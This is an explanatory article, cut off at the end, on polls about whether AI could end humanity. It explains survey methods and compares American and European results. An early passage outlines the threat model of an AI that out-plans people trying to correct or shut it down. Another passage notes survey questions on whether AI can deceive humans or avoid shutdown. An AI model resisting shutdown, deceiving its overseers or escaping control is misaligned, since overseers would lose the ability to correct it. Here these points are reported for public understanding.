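# Public opinion on AI as a threat to human existence, and how Japan and the West differ

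## What it means to be concerned that AI could end humanity

Public opinion on AI as an existential threat is what ordinary people believe and feel about the chance that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Pollsters have asked about it in many countries, most often in the United States and Britain. Commentators often claim that warnings in 2014 and 2015 from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates frightened the public, and that people in Western countries fear intelligent machines while people in Japan do not. Both claims rest on surveys, and the answers are harder to interpret than they seem. Someone who tells a pollster that she is "concerned" about AI and human survival may mean any of several things, and she may never have considered the matter before being asked.

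### The threat

An existential threat is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently end humanity's control of its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in 2002. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he applies it to both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives an example of the second kind, a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime under which people would go on living but with no prospect of a better future.

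Pollsters usually ask only about extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford research group that Bostrom founded, gave the practical reason, which is that "existential risk" is jargon, whereas everyone understands "extinction risk". As a result, a person who expects humanity to survive under permanent machine rule has to answer "no" to most of their questions.

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and "superintelligence" is AI far beyond them. Survey respondents often have simpler technology in mind. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018, they described AI as computer systems that do things which usually require human intelligence, and gave five everyday examples from a list that included blocking spam and translating languages. *Appendix B*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's questionnaire, shows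 that before people saw this description, 64% said that social robots use AI, but only 28% said the same of film and book recommendations from Netflix or Amazon. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research for the same centre, cites a British survey in which a quarter of respondents took "AI" to mean simply robots. An answer about robots is therefore poor evidence of what someone thinks about a superintelligent computer program, and vice versa.

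People asked about this risk are judging roughly the following argument, whether or not they have heard all of it. Companies may build an AI system that is far more capable than any human and pursues goals on its own. Nobody has a reliable method for making sure that those goals fit with ours. If they conflict, people will want to correct the system or switch it off, and a system that can out-plan them will have both a reason and the means to stop them. Humanity might then die out as a side effect of whatever the system was trying to achieve, without any malice on its part. *What are existential risks (x-risks)?*, an explainer that defends this argument, rests much of the case on the lack of any working plan for keeping such a system under human control. A sceptic can reject any step, for instance by doubting that anyone will build such a machine or by trusting engineers to solve the control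 problem first, and a single poll percentage does not show which steps sceptics reject.

### Four meanings of "concern"

*Perceived likelihood* is how probable a person thinks it is that AI will end humanity. Zhang and Dafoe's survey is a good model of how to ask about probability, although it asked about harm well short of extinction. It defined a global risk as an event that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to over 95%, for the chance of harmful consequences from AI within ten years. A separate question asked how large the damage would be. Many pollsters combine these two judgements, but it is important to keep them separate.

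*Worry* is how concerned a person says they feel about the outcome, whatever likelihood they give it. Surveys usually measure it on a scale from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all", as in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers future AI systems and human survival. Dreksler and colleagues note that such questions are ambiguous. Some respondents report how concerned they are given how unlikely they think the event is, while others report how concerned they would be if it happened. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can therefore sincerely answer "very concerned". The question also seldom specifies whether respondents should answer for themselves or for society.

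*Unprompted awareness* means naming AI as a possible cause of human extinction when the question does not mention AI. Measuring it requires asking people what, if anything, could cause humans to die out, and letting them answer in their own words. A German research team asked almost 15,000 adults an open question about which issues related to artificial intelligence had concerned them most in recent times. Because the question mentioned AI, the answers show which worries about AI come to mind first, but not whether people would have thought of AI without being prompted.

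*Issue priority* is how high a person ranks the threat from AI among public problems such as health care or the cost of living. Measuring it requires making respondents rank problems against each other, because respondents who rate each problem separately can call them all "very important".

A person can give a high probability that AI will wipe out humanity without worrying much about it, while someone who gives a low probability may worry a lot. Suppose a pollster asks Ruth, an invented 52-year-old school secretary, for the probability. She says 20%, because half seems too high and 5% too certain. She is not very worried, since it is a long way off if it happens at all and she can do nothing about it. Asked what could end the human race, she names nuclear war and then an asteroid, and she ranks AI last in a list of ten national problems. Her answers are consistent, yet a newspaper could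 use the first to report that the public is frightened, or any of the others to report that it is indifferent. Her 20% also needs careful interpretation. Most people would consider a one-in-five chance of death enormous if they were boarding an aeroplane, so her calm suggests that she means "possible, but I doubt it" more than she is making a forecast.

Research has covered these meanings unevenly. Using a database of questions about AI from surveys between 2014 and 2023, Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions in studies of the public dealt with what people know or judge to be true, 7% with behaviour and only 4% with emotion.

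### How a poll produces a figure

A poll's results depend on who is in its sample. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Quinnipiac University Poll does this by generating telephone numbers at random, so nobody can volunteer. In an opt-in panel, people sign up themselves, often through an advertisement or a website that offers rewards for completing surveys. According to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), opt-in surveys may have errors twice as large, on average, as surveys with probability samples. Opt-in surveys are also the norm, or close to it, in research on opinion about AI. Dreksler and colleagues report that only 18% of the AI surveys they could classify used a probability sample, while 43% recruited people online without trying to make them resemble the population.

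Opt-in panels are least reliable for measuring rare opinions, because some members click at random or say yes to everything to collect the reward. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that in an opt-in poll of December 2023, 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the identical question to its own randomly recruited panel a month later, the figure was 3%. In another Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Opt-in polls can be about as accurate as other methods for some purposes, including election polling, where many people hold each view. But when a pollster reports that a few per cent of the public are certain AI will kill everyone, careless respondents could account for a good part of the figure.

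Even a random sample comes out skewed, because some groups answer surveys more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose that graduates make up 35% of a population but 50% of a sample. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. If 30% of the graduates and 40% of the others say that AI might end humanity, the raw figure is 35% and the weighted figure is 36.5%. Pew typically adjusts for 12 characteristics at once. But if the non-graduates who answer surveys are unusually interested in technology, the weighted sample will still misrepresent non-graduates as a whole.

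Then comes the margin of error, which expresses how far a result is likely to stray from the truth merely because the pollster interviewed a sample. At the customary 95% confidence level, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *n* is the number of respondents and *p* is the share who gave a certain answer. Pollsters usually set *p* at 0.5, which gives the largest margin. For 2,000 respondents, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or about 0.022, which is plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 2.2 points of the true figure. Samples of this size are common. For example, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults about AI and human survival for Politico in September 2026, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

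The margin of error grows quickly as the sample gets smaller. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a poll of 1,067 people with a margin of 3 points, in which a subgroup of 160 has a margin of 8. Comparing two polls involves the uncertainty of both. With 2,000 people in each, the margin for a change in one answer is about 3 points, so a rise from 40% to 42% may be due to chance alone. Weighting also widens the margin, though in the graduate example only from 2.2 points to about 2.3.

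This arithmetic assumes random selection, so it has no firm basis for opt-in polls. PBS's *your guide to understanding polls* notes that some of them publish no margin at all. The margin also leaves out errors from people whom the pollster had no chance of reaching, people who declined to take part, and people who misunderstood the question. Pew Research Center estimates that the average total error, with these included, is about double the stated margin. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). Misunderstood questions are a more serious problem here than an error of 4 or 5 points, since it hardly matters whether 31% or 35% of a country takes the danger seriously.

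### Wording, and opinions made on the spot

A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how the pollster phrased the question or its answer options. Pollsters can detect one cleanly by splitting a sample at random and giving each part a different version. Zhang and Dafoe did this with a statement that a technology "requires careful management". About a third of their respondents read it about AI, a third about robots, and a third about both together. Agreement was 84%, 82% and 82%, so any wording effect on this question was too small for a survey of this size to distinguish from chance.

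Answer options seem to matter more. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of British adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the opposite and 43% called the two equal. In another British survey, from October 2023, 48% chose more risks and 38% more benefits. These were different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but at most 14% of people in the October survey could have given a middle answer. Earlier questions can also affect later answers, because five questions about killer drones put people in a different frame of mind from five about medical scans.

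Acquiescence bias is the tendency to give a positive answer when one has no opinion or finds the question confusing. It inflates agreement when pollsters ask whether people agree with a statement such as "AI could wipe out humanity". Pollsters can avoid this bias by asking for a probability or for a choice between two opposed statements.

These effects are strongest when people hold weak opinions, and there is good reason to expect weak opinions about AI ending humanity. Nobody has lived through such an event, and people cannot check their guesses against daily experience. According to one influential account in political science, people answer survey questions by averaging whatever considerations are on their minds, rather than by recalling a stored opinion. For AI and extinction, that could be a film, a headline from the same morning, or the previous question. The "don't know" answers in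 Zhang and Dafoe's survey are consistent with weak opinions. About 9% of respondents could not say how likely harmful consequences of AI were, and 15% could not say how bad they would be. For natural disasters, which people have at least seen on the news, the figures were 5% and 7%.

Those people could say they didn't know only because the researchers gave them that option. Dreksler and colleagues found a "don't know" option in just 11% of the questions in their database. Without one, most people will give an answer anyway, and some will do so even about things that do not exist. When the polling company Ipsos included a made-up politician in a 2022 survey, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about him. Pollsters could make their results more stable by combining several questions into one score, but 65% of the AI studies relied on single questions.

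Dreksler and colleagues judge that current polls are not yet much use for solidly understanding how the public thinks about AI risks. Their review is also limited as a basis for comparison with Japan, because it deals mainly with North America and Europe, above all the United States and Britain, and they warn against applying its findings to other regions. Its database contains only questions in English, so it would leave out a survey that a Japanese institute published only in Japanese.

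## How likely people say it is that AI will end humanity

In September 2026, Public First polled people in six Western countries for Politico, asking how great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The 2,064 American respondents answered online between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nil, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The remaining 15% or so gave no estimate.

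### One set of answers, many headlines

If only the strongest answer is counted, 17% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. Adding the "significant" answers raises the share to 37%, and adding the "moderate" ones raises it to 63%, which The Express Tribune and Landymore both round up to about two-thirds. In France, where Public First ran the same poll, 6.3% saw no risk. If the American share was similar, nearly 80% of Americans see at least a very small risk. Excluding people who gave no estimate raises these figures, for example from 63% to 74%.

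All of these figures are accurate, but the choice between 37% and 63% matters because only the second is a majority. The difference is the 26% who chose "moderate", the middle of the five answers that express a view. Respondents without a firm opinion often choose the middle of a scale. Some of the 26% will have thought about the risk and judged it moderate, while others will have picked the answer that seemed least likely to be wrong.

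The answer "almost certain" also describes a probability, while "significant" and "moderate" describe the size of a risk, which people judge partly by what is at stake. Many people would call a 2% chance of human extinction significant, even though they would consider a 2% chance of rain negligible. Someone who thinks AI will probably not destroy humanity can therefore consistently choose any answer except "almost certain". This means that 63% is not the share of Americans who think AI is likely to end humanity, and the poll doesn't measure that share.

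Landymore's headline goes further by presenting an answer about likelihood as an emotion. The 63% measures perceived likelihood, so it is not comparable with the 73% of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll in the same month that they were concerned about AI and human survival.

Some of the 17% who chose "almost certain" may have answered carelessly, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If a tenth of the sample paid no attention and picked at random among the six possible answers, including "don't know", they would account for fewer than 2 of the 17 percentage points. If they all picked the first answer on the list, and that answer was "almost certain", they would account for 10. The share choosing "almost certain" was about the same among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and people who had voted for Kamala Harris. Random clicking would produce that pattern,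 but so would a sincere belief unrelated to party.

Among Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain", so nearly all of this gap must come from people who chose "significant" or "moderate".

Public First also asked whether AI is now good enough that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should keep building more advanced systems for the benefits. 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Even if everyone who chose a pause saw at least a moderate risk, another 15% of Americans saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. The true figure is probably higher, because some people will support a pause for other reasons, such as jobs. Perhaps these respondents think the benefits are worth risking humanity's survival, or doubt that a pause would work, but the simpler explanation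 is that many of them did not mean very much by "moderate".

### Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain

Public First also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the other five countries. In each of the six countries, 55% to 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, and 22% to 33% thought the risk was very low or non-existent, according to the Ukrainian news site irtafax (2026).

Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, reports that among 2,094 French adults, 12.2% chose "almost certain", 23.5% "significant" and 26.6% "moderate", for a total of 62.3%. She adds that only the Germans and the Spanish were markedly less likely to see at least a moderate risk. The 55% at the bottom of the range must therefore be the German or Spanish figure. The 65% at the top is probably the British or Canadian figure, since the French and American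 totals are both a little lower.

The French and American totals are almost identical, but Americans were more likely to choose the strongest answer, "almost certain". The gap of nearly 5 points on that answer is too large to be explained by chance, as the margin for comparing two random samples of this size is about 2 points. According to irtafax, the average for "almost certain" across the six countries was 12%. The United States was at 17%, so the average for the other five was about 11%. For "moderate", the six-country average of 25.8% was almost the same as the American figure of 26%.

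This could mean that a larger minority of Americans than of French people is convinced that AI will destroy humanity. It could also mean that Americans are more willing to choose the most extreme answer on any list, or that the French translation of "almost certain" sounds stronger than the English. Americans seem much more pessimistic than the French if we use only the 17%, but not if we use the 63%. This problem may be worse in comparisons between more distant cultures, where habits of answering may differ more.

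In a later German poll, Bitkom, the trade association of the country's digital industry, surveyed 1,006 people aged 16 and over. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that just under half of them fear AI could wipe out humanity. etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) gives the figure as 49% and specifies that the question concerned AI acting on its own. This is slightly below the 55% or more of Germans who told Public First that there was at least a moderate risk, but the two results do not conflict. A person can see a moderate risk without fearing it, and Bitkom's question did not cover people deliberately using AI to destroy humanity. That difference could matter, because 80% of Bitkom's respondents said that AI in the wrong hands is a danger to humanity.

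Bitkom also found that 56% of Germans see AI as more of an opportunity for humanity than a risk. Since 49% feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and the two figures add up to 105%, at least 5% of respondents held both views. They may have thought the danger was real but remote.

### Why one poll found 27% and another 53%

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, in a poll by the American magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. The 25% in the title are the voters who said this and also left AI out of their top political issues. But Android Central reports that 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" in a YouGov poll for Yahoo in October 2025.

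If all three polls measured the same thing, the share of Americans who expected AI to end humanity fell by half in about seven months, then more than doubled by September, when Public First found 63%. Sampling error cannot explain swings this large, because the gap between The Argument's poll and YouGov's is 26 points and the margin of error for comparing them is about 3. Some opinions may really have changed. Public First's poll began the day after The New York Times reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slowing AI development. But nothing obvious happened between October and June that would have persuaded tens of millions of Americans that AI was safe.

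Differences between the questions are a better explanation. Extinction means nobody survives, whereas AI could "destroy humanity" in a looser sense by wrecking civilisation, or by taking away whatever people think makes them human. YouGov's 53% also includes everyone who answered "somewhat likely", which is a weak claim. The Argument polled registered voters and YouGov polled all adults, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. Unregistered adults are a minority, and almost all of them would have to think extinction likely for the figure to rise from 27% to 53%. Without a split-sample test, nobody can say how much each difference in wording contributed.

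Jain's respondents called extinction "likely", but his title describes them as thinking that AI "could" end humanity, which is a weaker claim. Far more than a quarter of voters would presumably agree that it could.

YouGov's respondents also judged other predictions about AI, and the results help to explain what the 53% had in mind:

- 64% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can.
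- 63% thought the same of AI becoming so advanced that humans can no longer control it.
- 60% expected AI to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change.

At least 10% of respondents therefore expected humans to lose control of AI but did not expect it to destroy humanity. On the question about destruction, these people count as sceptics, even if they expect the loss of control to be permanent. By similar arithmetic, at least 13% thought AI likely both to help with problems like cancer and to destroy humanity. The two beliefs are compatible, because an AI system able to cure cancer might also be able to escape human control. But some respondents may also have been answering "somewhat likely" to nearly everything.

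The item about uncontrollable machines may also have influenced the answers about destruction. YouGov dealt with a related problem in 2023, after a poll that first asked about a pause in AI development and then how concerned people were that AI might end humanity. Its researchers saw that the first question could make people think more negatively about AI, and that asking about concern implied AI could end humanity. In a new version, they asked how likely AI was to cause the end of the human race, with "impossible" as one of the possible answers. They asked about concern only if people did not choose that answer. They also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction so that it did not stand out. The list was based partly on answers that people gave in their own words in a previous poll.

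### "Could threaten" and "significant harm"

Some of the most quoted results come from questions that are easier to agree with. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, concluded from the poll that most Americans were "pretty terrified". De Gent (2023), in *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future, Poll Finds*, described the same 61% as people who think AI could threaten civilisation, though many people would probably survive a collapse of civilisation.

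The word "could" makes the statement easier to agree with, even more than the vagueness about the outcome does. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand should, strictly speaking, agree that AI could threaten humanity. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may also have raised the 61%. The poll is good evidence that most Americans did not dismiss the idea in 2023, but it gives very little indication of how probable they thought it was.

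The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. This statement is easy to accept, and the same wording would produce high figures for aviation or nuclear power. Significant harm could mean mass unemployment or widespread disinformation. The question also asks people to assume that proper safeguards are missing, so a respondent who fully expects good safeguards can still answer "very likely".

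The Institute also tested what people knew about AI, and placed three in five adults in a middle group. Just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and even fewer knew whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Both abilities are central to the argument that AI might escape human control, so most people who estimate the chance of extinction do so without knowing some of the most relevant facts. Better knowledge might not reassure them, since people with high scores were more likely than others to consider the risks a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. This does not prove that learning about AI makes people more cautious, because those who were already worried may have read more about it.

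| Date | Poll | Respondents (US) | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (published) | Reuters/Ipsos | 4,415 adults | AI could threaten humanity | 61% |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Very likely to cause significant harm without safeguards | 50% |
| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
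| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |

The table can't show whether opinion has changed over time, because no two rows share a question. Comparing the first and last rows would suggest that opinion barely moved in more than three years of major progress in AI, while comparing the last two would suggest a sharp rise in fear in a single summer. Measuring change requires asking similar samples an identical question at different times.

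### When people answer with a number

Asking for a percentage creates its own problems, although it should avoid those of words like "moderate" and "likely". The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran two surveys of American adults in 2023 with results that seem to contradict each other. In one, respondents chose from a scale of words, and the most common answer was that AI was "not at all likely" to cause human extinction. In the other, respondents gave the probability as a number, and the mean answer was 26% and the median 15%.

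The median is the answer in the middle when all the answers are in order from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. To see how the two can differ so much, imagine that only eleven people took part and gave these percentages:

0, 1, 5, 5, 10, **15**, 20, 30, 50, 50, 100

The median is the sixth answer, 15%. The eleven answers add up to 286, so the mean is 26%. Only four people gave a figure above 26%, and nobody gave one very close to it. If the person who said 100% had said 60% instead, the mean would fall to about 22%, while the median would stay at 15%.

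This distribution is skewed, with most answers bunched near the bottom of the scale and a long tail stretching towards the top. Skew is almost unavoidable when people estimate the probability of something they consider unlikely, because they cannot go below zero. A person who believes the chance is 1% can answer at most 1 point too low but up to 99 points too high, so careless answers do not cancel out. If 90% of a sample sincerely answers 5%, and the other 10% types random numbers between 0 and 100, which average 50, the mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%. That is nearly double the sincere answer, while the median remains at or very close to 5%.

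Another difficulty is that people prefer round numbers, so many more will say 10% or 50% than 13% or 42%. An answer of 50% is especially ambiguous, since some people use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Their answers are then counted as predictions that humanity has an even chance of being wiped out. Round numbers also make the median change in large jumps. In the example, if the person who said 15% had said 10%, that small change in one answer would have lowered the median by a third.

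Of Rethink Priorities' two figures, the median of 15% describes the typical person better than the mean. Few people have a considered forecast of human extinction, and the high answers, which pull up the mean, are the most likely to contain mistakes and guesses. If every answer were a considered forecast, the mean would have the advantage, because using the median would lose important information. The median would be the same whether the most worried people said 20% or 100%. The whole distribution would be more useful than either figure, including how many people said zero and how many said exactly 50%.

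Even a median of 15% is hard to reconcile with "not at all likely". Half of the respondents put the chance of extinction at 15% or more, which is about the chance of rolling a six with a die. Some people may consider that "not at all likely". Others may have believed the chance was practically nil but chosen 5% or 10% because zero looked too certain. Few people have any practice in telling 1% from 0.01%, which is a hundred times smaller. So more people probably see some risk than the verbal answers suggest, but they probably think it is smaller than their percentages imply.

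The same problem would arise in turning the answers to Public First's poll into an average probability. For the Americans who gave an estimate, "almost certain" could be counted as 95%, and "very small" and "none" as 1%. The mean is then about 39% if "significant" counts as 50% and "moderate" as 25%, or about 25% if they count as 20% and 5%. Both sets of values are defensible. In either case, 19 points of the mean come from the one-fifth of these respondents who chose "almost certain", so a claim about what the average American believes would depend heavily on a minority whose answers are difficult to interpret.

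These problems also affect comparisons between the public and specialists. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) asked registered American voters and AI experts to judge the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from AI. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. Some of this gap is probably real, since both groups judged the same list and differences in wording cannot explain it. But careless and "fifty-fifty" answers are likely to be more common among voters than among experts. Such answers raise the ratings of improbable events, so voters could appear somewhat more pessimistic than experts even if the two groups' considered opinions were the same.

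## How worried people say they are, and who worries most

People can reasonably worry about human extinction even if they think it is unlikely, because so much is at stake. A 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

People can also expect a catastrophe without worrying about it. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of these respondents, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. At least 20% considered it likely but were not concerned, perhaps because nobody can do anything about it, or because some religious believers don't regard it as a disaster. For AI, the two figures were almost equal, with 44% calling it likely and 46% concerned, though these were not necessarily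 the same people.

Saying "somewhat concerned" is also easy, and "not concerned at all" may sound callous when the subject is human extinction. Before YouGov had mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents in the same poll said they were concerned about humanity coming to an end. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to worry that humanity will end, so at least 23% of respondents either contradicted themselves or thought of nuclear war only when they saw it on the list. The same must be true of some of the 46% who were concerned about AI. One in ten respondents was concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion, and this group accounts for about 10 of the 46 percentage points for AI.

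The order of the questions made less difference than critics had feared. YouGov's original poll asked about a pause in AI development first, and the redesigned version asked about it later. In both, 46% of respondents were concerned.

### What the 73% are worried about

The highest recent American figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, in which 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The words "could", "potentially" and "threaten" make it easier to express concern, and nearly half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned.

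Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Even if everyone in the second group is also concerned about human survival, at least 40% of Americans, more than half of the 73%, are concerned about survival but don't regard autonomous AI as the greater danger. Some of them may be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, or of a government that puts AI in charge of its nuclear weapons. Both are real threats to human survival, but neither requires a machine with goals of its own. The 73% can't be taken as the share of Americans who worry about AI escaping human control.

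The 33% doesn't measure that share either. People who are terrified of both dangers had to choose one, and "harm to humanity" is broad enough to include the fraud and propaganda that people already use AI for.

Some respondents probably had something more ordinary in mind. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which he said the robots "came back and killed everybody", and added that he had no control over where AI was going. He could honestly tell a pollster that he was somewhat concerned about human survival, even though he worries mostly about his job.

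Quinnipiac's previous poll on AI gives another reason to suspect that general unease contributes to the result. In March 2026, it found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI in general and 42% were somewhat concerned. Six months later, the same share, 38%, were very concerned about human survival. Fear of extinction may have risen sharply over the summer, but the balance between people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their lives and those who expect the opposite barely changed. It is therefore at least as plausible that many people answer both questions from the same overall feeling about AI.

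It is also unclear how much even the "very concerned" would give up for safety. In the September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow development. So at least 8% of Americans were very concerned about human survival but did not choose to stop development.

### Worry about machines that act alone or outsmart people

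Other polls from the same month covered events that might lead to extinction but usually would not. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worry that people will use the models to do harm. Since both are majorities, some people must have both worries, which Quinnipiac's either-or question could not show. However, "harm people" includes events much less severe than human extinction, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers without anyone's instructions.

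In a poll of 1,206 adults by CNN and the research firm SSRS on 16 and 17 September, 88% were concerned about the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence, the South Korean journalist 임 (2026) reports in *“AI가 무섭다”…美 10명 중 9명, 기술 발전에 ‘기대보다 우려’*. Surpassing human intelligence is one step in the argument that AI could end humanity, but people can dislike the prospect without accepting the rest of the argument. They may expect to lose their jobs, or hate the thought of children growing up second best to AI. In March 2024, 14% of Americans already told YouGov that AI was more intelligent than people.

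In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This figure is easy to confuse with Quinnipiac's 73%. Human survival was not part of the Reuters/Ipsos question, so its 73% could include people whose only concern was fake videos in an election campaign.

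### Worry since 2023

YouGov has the best evidence on whether Americans' worry has changed, because it has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
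| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

Worry fell by 10 points between YouGov's first wave and the late 2024 poll, which the marketing publication MarketingProfs reported. If these were random samples, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. That calculation is less certain because YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but YouGov used similar methods each time, so the trend should be more reliable than any single figure.

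The fall in worry is surprising, because AI systems became far more capable during those 20 months. People may have got used to ChatGPT, which was only four months old in April 2023, and to talk of extinction, which was new to most of them then. Worry rose again in 2025, and YouGov recorded a 6-point increase between March and June alone.

In February and March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This result does not belong in the series because the question did not name AI, and respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

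By September 2026, 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates worried much less than conservatives, national worry about extinction was at its highest since YouGov began asking. If everyone who is not a liberal worried as much as conservatives did, the national total would exceed the 46% of April 2023 as long as liberals made up at least an eighth of adults, and their real share is well above that.

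Even so, the share of liberals who said they were worried in YouGov's poll was 12 points lower than the share of all Americans who did in Quinnipiac's. News about AI in the second half of September may account for some of the difference, but the questions were also different. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked whether it could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov's respondents answered online, where "not sure" was an option that 11% to 13% chose in 2023. Quinnipiac's respondents were interviewed by telephone, and only about 2% gave no answer. Some people who would have chosen "not sure" online may have told an interviewer they were "somewhat concerned".

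### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. Over the next three years, the share rose 19 points among liberals and fell 1 point among conservatives. Any rise in the national figure must therefore have come from liberals, and perhaps moderates.

Concern about AI in general has also risen, at least on the left. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026. This almost exactly matches the rise in liberals' worry about extinction. The match may be a coincidence, or liberals may have come to dislike AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, and then given gloomier answers to every question about it.

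This explanation does not work as well for the right. Pew found that concern about AI in daily life fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans between 2023 and 2026, while YouGov found that conservatives' worry about extinction hardly changed. If a general feeling about AI determined both answers, both should have fallen.

Democrats have only recently become the more worried party. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were 14 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021, the two parties were level in 2025, and Democrats were 7 points ahead in 2026. A study of Americans by the research group Clearer Thinking in October 2025 found that political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. By early 2026, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to worry that a technology would end the human race.

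President Trump's position may have contributed to the divide. He opposes slowing AI development and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People often adopt the views of politicians they support and reject those of politicians they dislike. But the timing alone can't show that this happened, and conservatives' steady worry about extinction suggests that Trump has not persuaded many of them on this point.

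The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question:

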